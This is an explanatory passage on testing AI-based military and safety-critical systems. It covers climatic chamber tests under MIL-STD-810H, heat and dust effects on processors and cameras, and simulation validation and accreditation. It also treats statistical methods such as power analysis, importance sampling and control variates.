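Civil aviation has gone further towards making coverage a requirement. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is expected to ask for test data that cover all of a system's declared operating conditions with enough "completeness and representativeness", a phrase that *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) quotes from EASA's concept paper. Completeness means that the necessary combinations are present. Representativeness means that the data reflect how the conditions are distributed in use. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) sets out a procedure for checking both and applies it to simulated near-collisions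 between aircraft. The team checks representativeness first and collects more data if the check fails. It checks completeness only after the data pass, because adding data would change the mix of combinations and invalidate an earlier count.

A combinatorial count alone would not satisfy such a rule, since it treats a pair of conditions that occurs every day like one that occurs once a year. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) therefore attaches probabilities to the operating conditions, so that the test cases can match how often each situation arises. An aviation authority can estimate many of those probabilities from years of recorded flights, and a military tester can do the same for terrain and weather. But the tester has to use intelligence estimates for the enemy's choice of decoys or the share of vehicles under camouflage nets, so it makes sense to score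 the model under several assumptions about them.

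## Tests in heat, sand and salt

Armed forces test the camera and processor to be used in the desert separately from the model, in chambers that heat the hardware, blow grit at it or spray it with salt water. Scoring the model on held-back images does not test this hardware. Engineers run these climatic tests mainly to find out whether equipment survives, but a machine-learning system also has to stay accurate during the exposure. A drone's camera and computer could come through a week of heat undamaged even though the model missed half its targets every afternoon.

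### The climatic methods of MIL-STD-810H

The usual American reference is MIL-STD-810H, the Department of Defense's *Environmental Engineering Considerations and Laboratory Tests*. The department issued this revision in January 2019 and amended it in May 2022. Its numbered methods cover stresses ranging from low air pressure to gunfire, and the following are most relevant to heat, sand and salt.

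| Method | Usual conditions | Usual duration |
|---|---|---|
| 501.7, high temperature, equipment in storage | Daily cycle peaking at 71 °C for hot, dry regions | At least seven 24-hour cycles |
| 501.7, high temperature, equipment running | Daily cycle peaking at 49 °C in open air, more in enclosed spaces | At least three 24-hour cycles |
| 510.7, blowing dust | Grains under 150 micrometres, about 10.6 g/m³, wind of 8.9 m/s | 6 hours at room temperature, then 6 hours hot |
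| 510.7, blowing sand | Grains of 150 to 850 micrometres, 0.18 to 2.2 g/m³, wind of 18 to 29 m/s | 90 minutes on each vulnerable face |
| 509.7, salt fog | 5 per cent salt solution at 35 °C | 24 hours of spray and 24 hours of drying, twice |

The two peak temperatures differ because sunlight heats trapped air. Open air in the hottest regions reaches about 49 °C, while air trapped in a parked vehicle or under a tarpaulin can reach 71 °C. A computer that has to run inside such a vehicle needs to be tested while running at 71 °C.

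The standard gives three sand concentrations. The lowest represents wind alone, 1.1 g/m³ represents places near moving ground vehicles, and 2.2 g/m³ represents places near helicopters over unpaved ground. Even at the middle concentration, a 29 m/s wind carries about 32 grams of sand per second through each square metre, so about 54 grams would hit a lens 2 centimetres across in 90 minutes.

The salt test alternates wet and dry periods because drying concentrates the salt and lets oxygen reach the metal. Ascott Analytical's *Test Methodology MIL 810H* (2025), a guide from a maker of test chambers, describes this as more realistic and potentially more damaging than continuous spray. A programme can use 48-hour wet and dry periods if 24-hour ones do not suit it.

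### Fitting the test to the expected use

These values are starting points. The Department of Defense describes MIL-STD-810H as a process for tailoring tests to a product's expected life, not as a set of design or test specifications. A laptop advertised as "tested to MIL-STD-810H" may therefore have passed only one mild test out of dozens. The claim is informative only if the maker names the test methods, levels and criteria for passing.

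Engineers begin tailoring with a life-cycle environmental profile, a list of the conditions an item will meet in storage, transport and use. They choose test methods that match those conditions, adjust the levels, and record their reasons. Macey (2025), in *Environmental and Shock Testing Standards for Military Equipment*, calls it a common mistake to assume that every method applies to every item. For example, *JOTP-011* (2014), a Pentagon procedure for testing munitions, exempts munitions launched underwater from the sand-and-dust test because they do not normally meet sand or dust. Other munitions undergo both the blowing-dust and the blowing-sand procedures. For salt fog, *JOTP-011* keeps the standard's default levels, with two 48-hour cycles of wetting and drying.

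Equipment can pass a test and still fail in use if the test profile is incomplete. Aerotech News reported on an Army laboratory that shook prototype brackets meant to hold communications equipment aboard a C-17 transport aircraft. The brackets survived the vibration of flight, but some cracked under the vibration of a ground vehicle on very rough terrain, which mattered because trucks would carry the equipment to the aircraft. A heat test can mislead in the same way if its profile covers a drone's flight but leaves out the hour the drone spends switched on beside a runway with no air moving over it.

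Planners also decide what counts as working. Intertek's *Demonstrating Environmental Readiness for Military and Defense Equipment* lists product performance during and after testing among the inputs to a test plan. Under the standard, a programme can require a minimum recall or frame rate. If the plan requires the computer only to stay on and pass its self-check, a computer running at 40 per cent of its normal speed will pass.

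### Commercial and automotive standards

Consumer electronics commonly carry an ingress-protection rating such as IP67, under a code published by the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The first digit covers solid objects and dust, and the second covers water. For a first digit of 6, testers expose the enclosure to fine talcum powder for up to eight hours, usually with its internal pressure kept below the pressure outside, and no dust may settle inside. This tests the seals as strictly as the military dust method does, and the pass criterion is stricter, because a military item may let some dust in if it keeps working.

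The IP dust test uses talc, which is too soft to scratch glass. Quartz sand can scratch it, so an IP6X camera may keep dust out in a sandstorm that ruins its lens. Commercial testers have abrasive methods outside the IP code. The IEC's dust and sand standard (1994) groups its tests into three families and treats the IP dust test as equivalent to one of its gentler methods. Only one of the standard's methods, Lc2, suits erosion by particles moving faster than 100 m/s. The usual speed range in MIL-STD-810H stops at 29 m/s. A grain at 100 m/s carries about twelve times the energy of the same grain at 29 m/s, so the commercial method is the better starting point for testing the window of a fast missile.

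Some civil salt tests last much longer than the usual military one, which takes four days. IEC's *Environmental Testing* (2017) describes eight cyclic salt-mist methods, the longest of which takes about eight weeks. Airliner equipment has its own standard, DO-160, which includes a salt-fog section. *Salt Fog Testing*, from the laboratory Dayton T. Brown, lists that section alongside the military method. The laboratory has a 21-foot-long chamber that holds entire vehicles.

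Car makers demand the most of individual chips. Under AEC-Q100, the industry's qualification standard for integrated circuits, a Grade 1 chip has to work in surroundings from −40 to 125 °C. The chip maker runs 77 chips from each of three production lots for 1,000 hours at high temperature, and none may fail. With no failures among 231 chips, the maker can claim at 90 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 per cent would fail (0.99²³¹ ≈ 0.10). A military programme often tests only one or two complete units in the chamber, which shows much less about variation between units. The 125 °C and the military 71 °C are not directly comparable, because the first applies close to the chip and the second to the air around the whole box. A qualified chip can also slow down to avoid overheating, and its maker does not have to show that a vehicle detector running on it is still fast enough.

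### Heat, processor speed and frame rate

A processor turns nearly all its electrical power into heat. Its temperature is roughly that of the surrounding air plus a rise proportional to power:

T(chip) = T(air) + P × R

P is the power in watts and R is the thermal resistance, the number of degrees the chip warms per watt. When the chip nears its temperature limit, its control software reduces the clock speed, which engineers call thermal throttling.

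Suppose a drone's processor draws 30 watts while analysing 30 frames a second, has a thermal resistance of 1.5 °C per watt, and must stay at or below 95 °C. In air at 25 °C, the chip settles at 70 °C. In air at 49 °C, it reaches 94 °C and still runs at full speed, so it passes the open-air test with one degree to spare. In air at 71 °C, it would reach 116 °C, so the software has to cut the power to (95 − 71) / 1.5 = 16 watts. If speed is proportional to power, the frame rate falls to 16 a second.

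If dust clogs the cooling fins and raises the thermal resistance to 2 °C per watt, the chip still runs at full speed at 25 °C, because it reaches only 25 + 30 × 2 = 85 °C. At 71 °C it can draw only 12 watts and manages 12 frames a second. Testers would have predicted 16 frames a second from a heat test with clean fins, and 30 from a test with dusty fins at room temperature. Real processors lower their voltage along with their clock speed and leak more current when hot, so measured values will differ from this simple model. But the slowdown does start suddenly in real processors, so testers cannot predict performance at 71 °C by drawing a straight line through results at 25 and 49 °C.

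A vehicle moving at 15 metres a second travels 0.5 metres between frames at 30 frames a second, and 1.25 metres at 12 frames a second. The model may label each frame as well as before, in which case an accuracy score computed image by image would not change.

The harm appears in the software that links detections into tracks. A simple tracker assumes that two boxes in successive frames belong to the same object if they overlap enough. For a motorcycle 2 metres long crossing the view at that speed, the boxes at 30 frames a second overlap by 1.5 / 2.5, or 60 per cent of their combined length. At 12 frames a second, they overlap by 0.75 / 3.25, or 23 per cent. A tracker that requires 30 per cent would then treat the motorcycle as a new object in every frame. Better trackers can handle the smaller overlap because they predict where the object will be next, but the prediction fails when the rider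 brakes or turns.

It matters even more whether the software discards or queues the frames it cannot process in time. If it discards them, its answers stay current, but if it queues them while the camera still delivers 30 a second, then after ten seconds it will be working on the 120th frame, which the camera took six seconds earlier, when the vehicle was 90 metres back.

### Heat in the camera

Heat also makes image sensors noisier. Electrons leak into each pixel even in darkness, and as a rule of thumb this dark signal doubles with every 6 to 8 °C of warming. If it doubles every 7 °C, a pixel that collects one dark electron per frame at 25 °C will collect 64 at 67 °C. Leaving aside noise from the camera's own circuits, the random noise is about the square root of all the electrons collected. In a bright scene that delivers 400 electrons to the pixel, this warming lowers the signal-to-noise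 ratio only from 20 to 18.6, but in a dim scene that delivers 25, the ratio falls from 4.9 to 2.7. A tester who used only daylight pictures in a hot chamber would therefore find almost no effect. In the field, a camera that shares a sealed box with a heavily loaded processor may stay hot even on a cool desert night.

### Dust in the air and sand on the lens

A dust grain on a camera lens is far out of focus, so it usually dims part or all of the picture rather than showing as a dark spot. A grain half a millimetre wide covers about 1.6 per cent of an aperture 4 millimetres across but 25 per cent of an aperture 1 millimetre across, so the same dirt affects small, cheap cameras more.

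Scratches on a camera scatter light from the sun or a headlamp across the image, which lowers contrast. Suppose a vehicle has a brightness of 100 and the ground behind it 80. The contrast, defined as the difference divided by the sum, is 20 / 180, or 11 per cent. If scattered light adds 40 to both, the contrast drops to 20 / 260, or 7.7 per cent. The scratches remain after the storm, but the loss of contrast varies with the angle of the sun, so a check of the scratched camera under flat indoor lighting could easily miss it.

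Dust and fog affect lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, more because its light has to cross the cloud twice. In fog with a visibility of 200 metres, the share of light that remains after R metres is about e^(−0.015R). For the trip to a target and back, the share is e^(−0.03R), or 22 per cent for a target at 50 metres and 5 per cent at 100 metres. Reflections also weaken with the square of distance, even in clear air, so the return from 100 metres is about eighteen times weaker than the return from 50. A dirty window that passes 90 per cent of the light each way reduces the return by a further 19 per cent.

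A dust cloud also reflects lidar pulses itself. Phillips, Guenther and McAree, in *When the Dust Settles* (2017), measured lidar behaviour in fine airborne dust and found that false readings clustered at the near edge of the cloud rather than appearing at random. Dust typically began to affect the readings once it let through less than about 71 to 74 per cent of the light, although this varied with conditions. The sensors could still measure the distance to a poorly reflecting target when only 6 per cent got through. For a model trained in clear air, the clustering is probably more troublesome than missing points, because a cluster looks like a wall rather than empty space.

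### Salt films and corroded contacts

Salt can degrade a model's input in two ways. Sea spray dries on a lens or lidar window and leaves a film of crystals that scatters light much as scratches do, though crew can wash it off. Salt also corrodes electrical contacts, which happens more slowly and is harder to see. If corrosion adds 0.2 ohms to a contact that carries 2 amperes, the voltage falls by 0.4 volts. A 5-volt camera that tolerates a drop of 5 per cent, or 0.25 volts, may then restart or lose frames, and the model will receive stale or broken input even though nothing is wrong with the network or lens.

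The salt-fog method suits the second route better than the first. Testers normally operate the item after the last drying period, and they may rinse it gently to examine the corrosion. Rinsing removes the film that would have obscured the camera's view. In the Army laboratory's 48-hour salt test of a new power cable, which Aerotech News also described, the connectors' coating deteriorated slightly, but the cable stayed watertight and the engineers expected it to work normally electrically. Those results are a sound basis for approving a cable, but for a camera, a tester would also need to score the model before anyone rinsed the lens.

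### Image-corruption benchmarks

Computer scientists first studied such damage mostly by altering pictures. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the best-known collection, which applies 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, fog and frost, to a standard set of photographs at five levels of severity. ResNet-50, then a widely used network, gets about 76 per cent of the clean photographs right and about 39 per cent of the corrupted ones. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (Michaelis and colleagues, 2019) extended the idea to object detectors and found that some kept only 30 to 60 per cent of their original performance.

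These results showed that a network may fail on a picture that a person can still read. They are much less useful for setting a military camera's operating limits. The third level of fog does not correspond to a visibility in metres, and no level of noise corresponds to a sensor temperature. The benchmark also corrupts each picture separately, whereas a real scratch can hide the same part of the view in every frame of a flight. The computer running the benchmark stays cool, so the test cannot show whether heat would slow the frame rate.

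### Scoring the model inside the chamber

A programme can measure accuracy during heat exposure by adding a scored task to the existing high-temperature method, which includes a procedure for running equipment. The engineers put the complete unit in the chamber, with its real camera, computer, cables and enclosure. A screen or projector outside plays moving scenes to the camera through a window, and a lens makes the targets appear distant. The scenes should include dim light and small targets, because the noise calculation predicts trouble with both.

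The team first runs every scene at room temperature. It then puts the unit through the daily heat cycle with the processor under its full mission load, and repeats the scenes near the peak, once the internal temperatures have settled. Throughout, it records the chip's temperature and clock speed, the number of frames processed, the age of each answer, and whether the system found each vehicle in time. After the unit cools, the team runs the scenes once more. Throttling should stop once the chip is cool, so any remaining loss of performance points to lasting damage.

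If the score falls, the engineers need to know which part is responsible. They can save the pictures that the hot camera took and process them on a cool computer, and they can feed clean recordings to the hot computer. The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Vehicles found in time | Cool computer | Hot computer |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures from cool camera | 94% | 86% |
| Pictures from hot camera | 92% | 80% |

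The hot camera alone lowers the score by 2 points, and the hot computer alone lowers it by 8. If the losses added up, the hot system would score 84 per cent, but it scores 80, so the two faults make each other worse. Better cooling for the computer would recover 12 points in the heat, and a better camera only 6.

Using the same scenes each time also makes small losses easier to detect. Suppose a system is tested on 1,000 scenes when cool and again when hot. When hot, it fails on 40 scenes it had handled when cool and succeeds on 10 it had failed. The net loss is 3 percentage points, with a standard error of about 0.7 points if the scenes are independent. The standard error would be about 1.2 points if the two tests used different sets of 1,000 scenes and the scores were 94 and 91 per cent. Even with 1,000 scenes, results from one unit are still weak evidence about the next unit off the production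 line, which may have a worse joint between its chip and its heat sink.

Dust needs a different arrangement, because the standard concentration of 10.6 g/m³ cuts visibility to roughly 5 metres if the grains are about 20 micrometres across. That concentration is useful for finding leaks in a seal, but no camera could find a vehicle through several hundred metres of it. Testers can run the dust and sand methods as written and score the model afterwards through the dirty or scarred lens. To score the model with dust in the air, they would need a longer tunnel with a much thinner cloud, or a field trial. Salt fog is also hard to see through, so the natural time to score the model is during the drying periods, while the crystals are still on the glass.

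### Conditions a chamber leaves out

Engineers mostly apply one stress at a time, partly so that they can tell what caused a failure. But separate tests can miss combined effects, as the example of the clogged cooling fins showed. Macey reports growing use of chambers that combine stresses such as temperature, humidity and vibration. These would help with loose connectors on a hot, shaking vehicle, but Macey's examples don't include sand or salt.

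The order of separate tests also affects the result. *What is the correct order for Sand, Dust, and Salt Fog*, from the test laboratory NTS, quotes guidance in the standard that running salt and sand tests on the same item is generally inappropriate, but that salt should come first if a programme must do both. Sand can strip paint or another protective coating, and the item might then corrode in a salt test it would otherwise have passed. Testing salt first makes sense for judging the coating as it left the factory. On a desert coast, though, equipment can be exposed to sand and salt in any order, and passing in the recommended order doesn't show how it resists salt once sand has worn its coating away. A programme that expects to operate there has good reason to test a second unit with sand first, then salt.

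Ageing is harder to reproduce. For some heat-driven faults in chips, engineers can estimate it with the Arrhenius equation, which relates the speed of a chemical process to temperature. With a commonly assumed activation energy of 0.7 electronvolts, a chip ages about 78 times faster at 125 °C than at 55 °C, so 1,000 hours in an oven at the higher temperature represent nearly nine years of service at the lower one. The calculation holds only for faults with that activation energy, so it doesn't apply to mechanical faults such as a lens working loose in its mount.

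Corrosion has no comparably dependable conversion. The National Weather Service's Sterling Field Support Center uses a rule of thumb that a sensor which survives 30 days in its salt-fog chamber will most likely survive for years in use. MIL-STD-810H, however, states that its own salt-fog test is generally unreliable for predicting the service life of different materials or coatings. The rule may work for weather sensors that the agency has used for decades, because it can compare chamber results with service records, but a new camera housing has no such records. A defence research project described by SERDP-ESTCP planned to compare samples from a new accelerated test with samples left outdoors, and to go ahead only if the damage matched in type as well as severity. That is the right standard for cameras too, because a chamber that pits the housing but leaves the glass clear would not show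 how salt exposure affects the camera's vision.

The scene a sensor records is also hard to reproduce in a laboratory. A projector can show a desert, but it cannot easily reproduce heat shimmer, which builds up as light crosses hundreds of metres of turbulent air. Sun-warmed ground can reach the same temperature as a parked vehicle, so the contrast between them almost vanishes in a thermal image. At sea, glare and waves create moving bright patches that a salt chamber does not reproduce. The radar experiments on vehicle recognition showed how heavily a network can rely on the background, so testers need to confirm a good score on a projected scene with trials in real deserts and at sea.

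### Technology readiness levels

Programme managers often summarise a technology's maturity with a technology readiness level, a number from 1 to 9. Level 1 means someone has observed the basic principles, level 7 means a prototype has worked in an operational environment, and level 9 means the actual system has been proven in one. A high level and a set of climatic test certificates do not by themselves show that a model is ready for the desert.

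Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, argue that a model can reach technology readiness level 7 and still fail on inputs unlike its training data, because a programme can earn the level with a demonstration that never includes such inputs. They point out that mechanical parts tend to fail in repeatable ways, so engineers learn more from one good demonstration of a gearbox than from one of a neural network. The scale also does not explicitly cover the quality of the training data or whether operators know when to distrust the output.

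When engineers replace the model in a fielded camera with a retrained one, the climatic results for the glass, seals and processor still hold, but the error rates measured in the chamber apply only to the old model. If the new model is larger and runs hotter, the frame rate also needs retesting. A single readiness number for the whole camera would not show which results are still valid.

Browne and Bailey propose replacing the single number with five criteria that a system must pass separately: alignment with commanders' intent and rules, justified confidence, governance, data readiness and human readiness. Justified confidence is closest to climatic testing because it requires measured error rates across varied and stressful conditions and a decision about whether those rates are tolerable for the mission. The criteria remain largely qualitative, so officials could still pass a system on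 weak evidence. A programme could make this much harder for the confidence criterion by requiring a measurement, for each model version, of the share of vehicles found in time at 71 °C with dusty cooling fins and a sand-worn lens.

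## Simulation in place of field trials

Testers use simulation, which means running a model of a system and its surroundings through time, to cover much of what physical tests do not. A heat chamber can reproduce desert heat but not enemy air defences. A test range can reproduce those defences only in part, and every flight uses money, range time and sometimes the weapon itself. A computer may run ten thousand engagements overnight, but the results are useful only if the model behaves like the real world in the respects that decide the outcome.

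### Why testers simulate

Some threats are not available on test ranges. For example, a model that sorts radar signals cannot train on transmissions an enemy has not yet made. The National Academies' *Digital Infrastructure Needs for Operational Testing* (2021), a chapter from a study of American test ranges, suggests generating sample signals from simulations that analysts improve as intelligence arrives. Testers cannot check these signals against the real emitter until someone records its transmissions.

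Secrecy is another reason to use simulation, because foreign observers can watch an open-air test and learn what a new system does. Hypersonic missiles need enormous test ranges, and each flight destroys an expensive missile. Nobody can stage a full-scale live test of a weapon designed to disable all the computers and communications nearby. Radio trials are also hard to repeat, as *Real-time Digital RF Emulation* (2024) points out, which is a problem when a system needs many similar recordings for training.

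Simulation can also show how close a success came to failure. Suppose an interceptor must explode within 5 metres of its target, and in a live shot it explodes at 4 metres. The shot counts as a success, but a thousand simulated shots in slightly different winds might show that one in four would have missed.

The US Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (Manual 5000.102, 2024) gives examples of when simulated results may support an evaluation. They include threats that testers cannot obtain, missions too large or dangerous to stage, and unavailable friendly forces. Saving money is not among the examples, although the phrase "other defensible constraints" could cover it.

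Opinions differ on how far simulation can replace live testing. *A Mission Engineering Framework for Uncrewed Aerial Vehicle Design in GNSS-Denied Environments* (2026) emphasises simulation's speed and scale where physical tests are slow or sparse. The National Academies committee thought simulation unlikely to reduce the load on test ranges, because flexible new systems need so much testing anyway. In a study of digital engineering, the Defense Science Board (2024) concluded that digital models cannot substitute for real-world tests of complex phenomena. The committee and the Board have the better argument where nobody has measured the simulator's error, because more runs of an inaccurate model do not make its results more accurate.

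Machine learning makes this problem worse. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* lists greater use of simulation among its responses to the unpredictability of learned models, and simulation lets testers try many more inputs. But a network that reacts to tiny differences between inputs may also react to those between a simulated picture and a real one.

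### Four forms of simulation

| Form | What is real | What is simulated | Usual speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software-only | Often the trained model itself | Sensor, vehicle, surroundings and opponent | Many runs at once, often faster than real time |
| Hardware in the loop | The computer, receiver or other equipment under test | The signals that reach it | Real time |
| Digital twin | Measurements from the system it copies | The system and its surroundings | Varies |
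| Live, virtual and constructive | Some vehicles and crews, plus people in simulators | The simulators' vehicles and any fully simulated forces | Real time |

Software-only runs are the cheapest to repeat. They can use the same trained network as the drone, but they normally leave out the drone's processor, so they would not show the drop in frame rate in hot weather.

Hardware-in-the-loop tests connect real equipment to a simulated environment. To test a radar, engineers capture its outgoing pulse and feed it an artificial echo. For a target 15 kilometres away, the echo must arrive 100 microseconds after the pulse, weakened by distance and shifted in frequency by the target's motion. *Real-time Digital RF Emulation* represents each radio system as a node in a network. Each node combines its own signal with those arriving from other nodes, so engineers can divide the calculation among several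 processors. Microwave Journal's *Integrated RF Digital Engineering Tools Support the Defense System Lifecycle* describes RFView, a commercial product that connects flight hardware to a simulated radio environment. Because the hardware runs in real time, a thousand ten-minute missions would occupy one test bench for about a week.

A digital twin differs from an ordinary simulation mainly in how long engineers maintain it. *AI-Augmented Multi Function Radar Engineering with Digital Twin* (2020), by researchers at the defence company Thales, describes a twin that follows a radar from prototype to retirement. Engineers use it first to try designs, then to predict faults, and later to prepare missions and train operators. The Aegis naval combat system has a twin on board that can run alongside the real system. If engineers don't update a twin after an upgrade, it no longer matches the real equipment.

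Live, virtual and constructive testing combines real equipment, people in simulators and fully simulated forces. Two real fighters might fly over a range with four more whose pilots sit in simulators, against thirty aircraft controlled by software. This gives crews a battle of realistic size. However, a real radar receives no echo from a simulated aircraft, so the software has to insert the aircraft into the fighter's displays or data links. If it does so after the stage where a learned detector would process the radar signal, the exercise tests the crew's tactics but not the detector.

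### Synthetic data

Simulators also produce synthetic data, meaning artificial examples for training or testing a model. *RASPNet* (2024) is an airborne radar dataset with 100 scenarios from across the contiguous United States. Each scenario has 10,000 versions of the clutter, the unwanted echo from the ground, for a total of a million examples and more than 16 terabytes. Researchers can use the dataset to compare algorithms on the same data or to pretrain a network before adapting it to another site. But the versions of a scenario are not independent because they share the same terrain, so the 100 scenarios matter more than the million examples when judging whether a model will work on unfamiliar terrain.

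The choice of synthetic scenes matters as much as their number. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* describes the German rail project AI-LOK, in which researchers turned a statistical description of operating conditions into concrete test cases and rendered them in simulators. The cases served as prototypes for testing an object detector for trains.

A test can overstate a model's performance if its scenes come from the same simulator as the training data. If that simulator draws every tank with an unnaturally sharp shadow, the model can learn to identify tanks by the shadow, and it will still score well. Keeping the test scenes secret does not help, because they contain the same mistake. Testers need real examples, or at least a second simulator that another team built from different assumptions.

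### Validation and accreditation

Two Department of Defense documents set the American rules. *DoD Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation* (2024), or Instruction 5000.61, covers models and simulations throughout the department. Manual 5000.102 adds procedures for simulations that replace required live data in operational and live-fire tests. Both distinguish verification, which checks that a simulation matches its developers' description, from validation, which checks how accurately it represents the real world for a stated use. Accreditation is the official decision to accept the simulation for that use.

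Suppose testers want to simulate a drone that looks for trucks in the desert. They first state the simulation's intended use, including what decision the results will support, how they will run the simulation and what outputs they need. They might want to estimate the share of trucks the drone finds from 1,000 metres in daylight, with and without dust, to help decide whether to field it. Accreditation would then not cover night flights or tanks. At this stage, the accrediting organisation also sets its criteria, including how much uncertainty it will accept. It might require the simulated share to be within 5 percentage points of the share found in live tests. Setting this limit early stops officials from choosing one to fit an error they have already seen.

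Testers next gather reference data from the real world. The manual requires live conditions to match the simulated ones and to span as much of the intended use as possible. It also bars testers from validating a simulation with data that its developers used to create, fit or train it. The Defense Intelligence Agency makes the final decision on whether a representation of foreign forces is valid. Its evidence about a new enemy system may be partly inferred, so its approval does not remove the uncertainty.

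Testers use a power analysis to decide how many live trials they need. It calculates how likely a test is to detect an error of a given size. Suppose the simulator predicts that a drone will find 90 per cent of trucks, but the true figure is 80 per cent. At the conventional 5 per cent significance level, testers need about 85 independent live passes for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the error. If the true figure is 85 per cent, they need about 315. With only 20 passes, they would detect the 10-point error about one time in five. Finding no significant difference in a small number of passes is therefore poor evidence that the simulator is accurate.

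Testers then compare the two sets of results, condition by condition. Suppose that half the passes take place in dust and the results are:

| Trucks found | Simulated | Live |
|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 98% | 90% |
| Dust | 72% | 80% |
| Average | 85% | 85% |

The averages are identical, but the simulator is wrong by 8 points in both conditions. It would mislead a commander planning a flight in clear air and give the wrong average for any other mix of weather.

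After comparing results, testers have to quantify two kinds of error. Statistical error comes from chance and shrinks with more runs. After 10,000 independent simulated passes with a 90 per cent success rate, the standard error is 0.3 points. Systematic error stays the same however many runs there are. If the simulated dust is too thin, a million passes could give a precise success rate that is 10 points too high. The manual requires estimates of both errors, even where live data are missing.

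Where there are no live data, testers can vary the assumptions, compare the simulation with a more detailed one, ask experts or validate its parts separately. The manual also allows them to extrapolate from physical laws, provided they understand the limits and quantify the uncertainty. Extrapolation works better for some parts of a simulation than for others. Optics can predict how much light a dust cloud removes, but no comparable law predicts whether a neural network will still recognise a truck through it. According to the manual, the lack of live data may prevent accreditation in some cases.

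The service's operational test agency decides whether to accredit a simulation for operational tests, and the organisation that runs live-fire tests decides for those. For programmes on the Pentagon's oversight list, the simulation must be accredited before the simulated runs that count, unless the Pentagon's operational test office grants a waiver. That office reviews the validation plan at least 30 days beforehand and later analyses the results independently.

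Neither document sets a numerical limit on acceptable error, which is reasonable because a training game and a missile test need different limits. An outsider therefore learns little from the word "accredited" without the stated use and criteria. Retraining a detector could also make the same simulated scenes inadequate, because the new detector may rely on details of the picture that the old one ignored.

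### How driverless-car developers check simulators

Driverless-car developers face a similar shortage of rare events. Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that their fatality rate is no worse than that of American drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Developers therefore use simulation, but they can check their simulators against enormous numbers of recorded journeys.

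In the simplest check of a simulator, engineers recreate a recorded scene and run the software version that was in the car that day. If the simulated car brakes half a second later than the real one did, they can look for the cause in the sensor model, the vehicle model or the timing. Repeating this with thousands of recordings shows how large such errors usually are and where they cluster.

Replay becomes less realistic when engineers test new software, because recorded drivers cannot react to it. If the new version brakes earlier, the driver behind still follows the recorded path. Developers therefore build models of other road users and validate those too. In the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, which Montali and colleagues introduced in 2023, each entrant simulates 32 possible eight-second continuations of a recorded scene. The score measures how probable the real behaviour is under the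 distribution of simulated behaviour, using features such as speed, distance to other objects and collisions.

Armed forces can record training flights to get reference data on their own vehicles and on ordinary terrain and weather, but not on enemy behaviour. When friendly pilots play the enemy in an exercise, the data describes how friendly pilots behave, so it is useful but weaker evidence of how an enemy would.

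### Searching for failures and estimating their frequency

Random simulation is a poor way to find rare faults. Suppose a drone's collision-avoidance system fails in 20 per cent of encounters where another aircraft emerges from cloud at close range, and such encounters happen on one flight in 10,000. The overall failure rate is one in 50,000 flights, so 10,000 random simulated flights would probably contain no failures.

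A search algorithm uses each result to choose the next test. If a drone passes an aircraft at 300 metres in one run, the algorithm changes the speeds, angles or cloud height and keeps the changes that bring the two closer. It can find a collision in far fewer runs than random sampling, and engineers can then study the cause. But the share of runs that end in a collision does not estimate the collision rate in service, because the algorithm steers the tests towards bad conditions. A search that finds no failure also does not prove that none exists.

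Importance sampling allows testers to make dangerous conditions common and still estimate how often failures will happen. They give every run a weight equal to its real probability divided by its probability in the test:

weight = p(real) / p(test)

In the drone example, testers could put the close encounter in half of 10,000 runs. They would then expect about 1,000 failures. Each has a weight of (1/10,000) / (1/2), or 1/5,000, so the estimated failure rate is

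(1,000 × 1/5,000) / 10,000 = 0.00002

which is one in 50,000, as it should be. The estimate has a relative standard error of about 3 per cent. Random simulation would need roughly 55 million flights to match it.

In real problems, testers do not know in advance which conditions cause failures. In *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), Feng and colleagues trained the simulated vehicles around the one being tested to make dangerous manoeuvres at critical moments. They reported evaluations between a thousand and a hundred thousand times faster than with ordinary traffic. But if the chosen test conditions neglect some other kind of failure, the method may miss it entirely, or a single such failure may carry so much weight that it dominates the estimate.

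The estimate also depends on accurate real-world probabilities. If it assumes that close encounters happen on one flight in 10,000 but they happen on one in 1,000, the true failure rate is ten times the estimate. Past frequencies are not a dependable guide to hostile action, because an enemy who learns that the drone fails near clouds may wait beside one. It is better to report the 20 per cent failure rate in the bad encounter and let planners consider how often an enemy could create it.

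### Combining simulated and live trials

Testers can reduce the number of live trials without assuming that the simulator is accurate. They simulate each live trial under the same conditions and measure how closely the simulated and live results correlate. Suppose an unmanned boat stops an average of 12 metres from its intended docking point over a set of live trials. Simulations of those trials average 11 metres, while a very large set of simulations covering all the intended conditions averages 10. The live trial conditions were evidently slightly harder than average, so testers should adjust the live average downwards.

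Statisticians call this method a control variate. The adjusted estimate is

live average − b × (simulated average for those trials − overall simulated average)

The factor b is the slope that best predicts live results from simulated ones. If b is 0.9, the estimate is 12 − 0.9 × (11 − 10), or 11.1 metres. If the simulator always gives a distance 3 metres too short, the estimate doesn't change, because the same error appears in both simulated averages and cancels out.

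The saving depends on the correlation ρ between paired results. With the best value of b, the variance of the estimate falls to 1 − ρ² of its former value. Variance is inversely proportional to the number of trials, so the number of live trials needed for the same precision falls by the same proportion. This assumes that the simulator's overall mean is well known. If each extra simulation is slow, as with hardware in the loop, the saving is smaller:

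| Correlation | Live trials still needed, simulator's mean well known | Live trials still needed, only one extra simulation per live trial |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 19% | 60% |
| 0.7 | 51% | 76% |
| 0.3 | 91% | 96% |

A programme that needed 100 live trials would need 19 with a correlation of 0.9, plus perhaps one more because it has to estimate b from the same data. With a correlation of 0.3 it would still need 91, and the simulator might cost more than the nine trials it saved.

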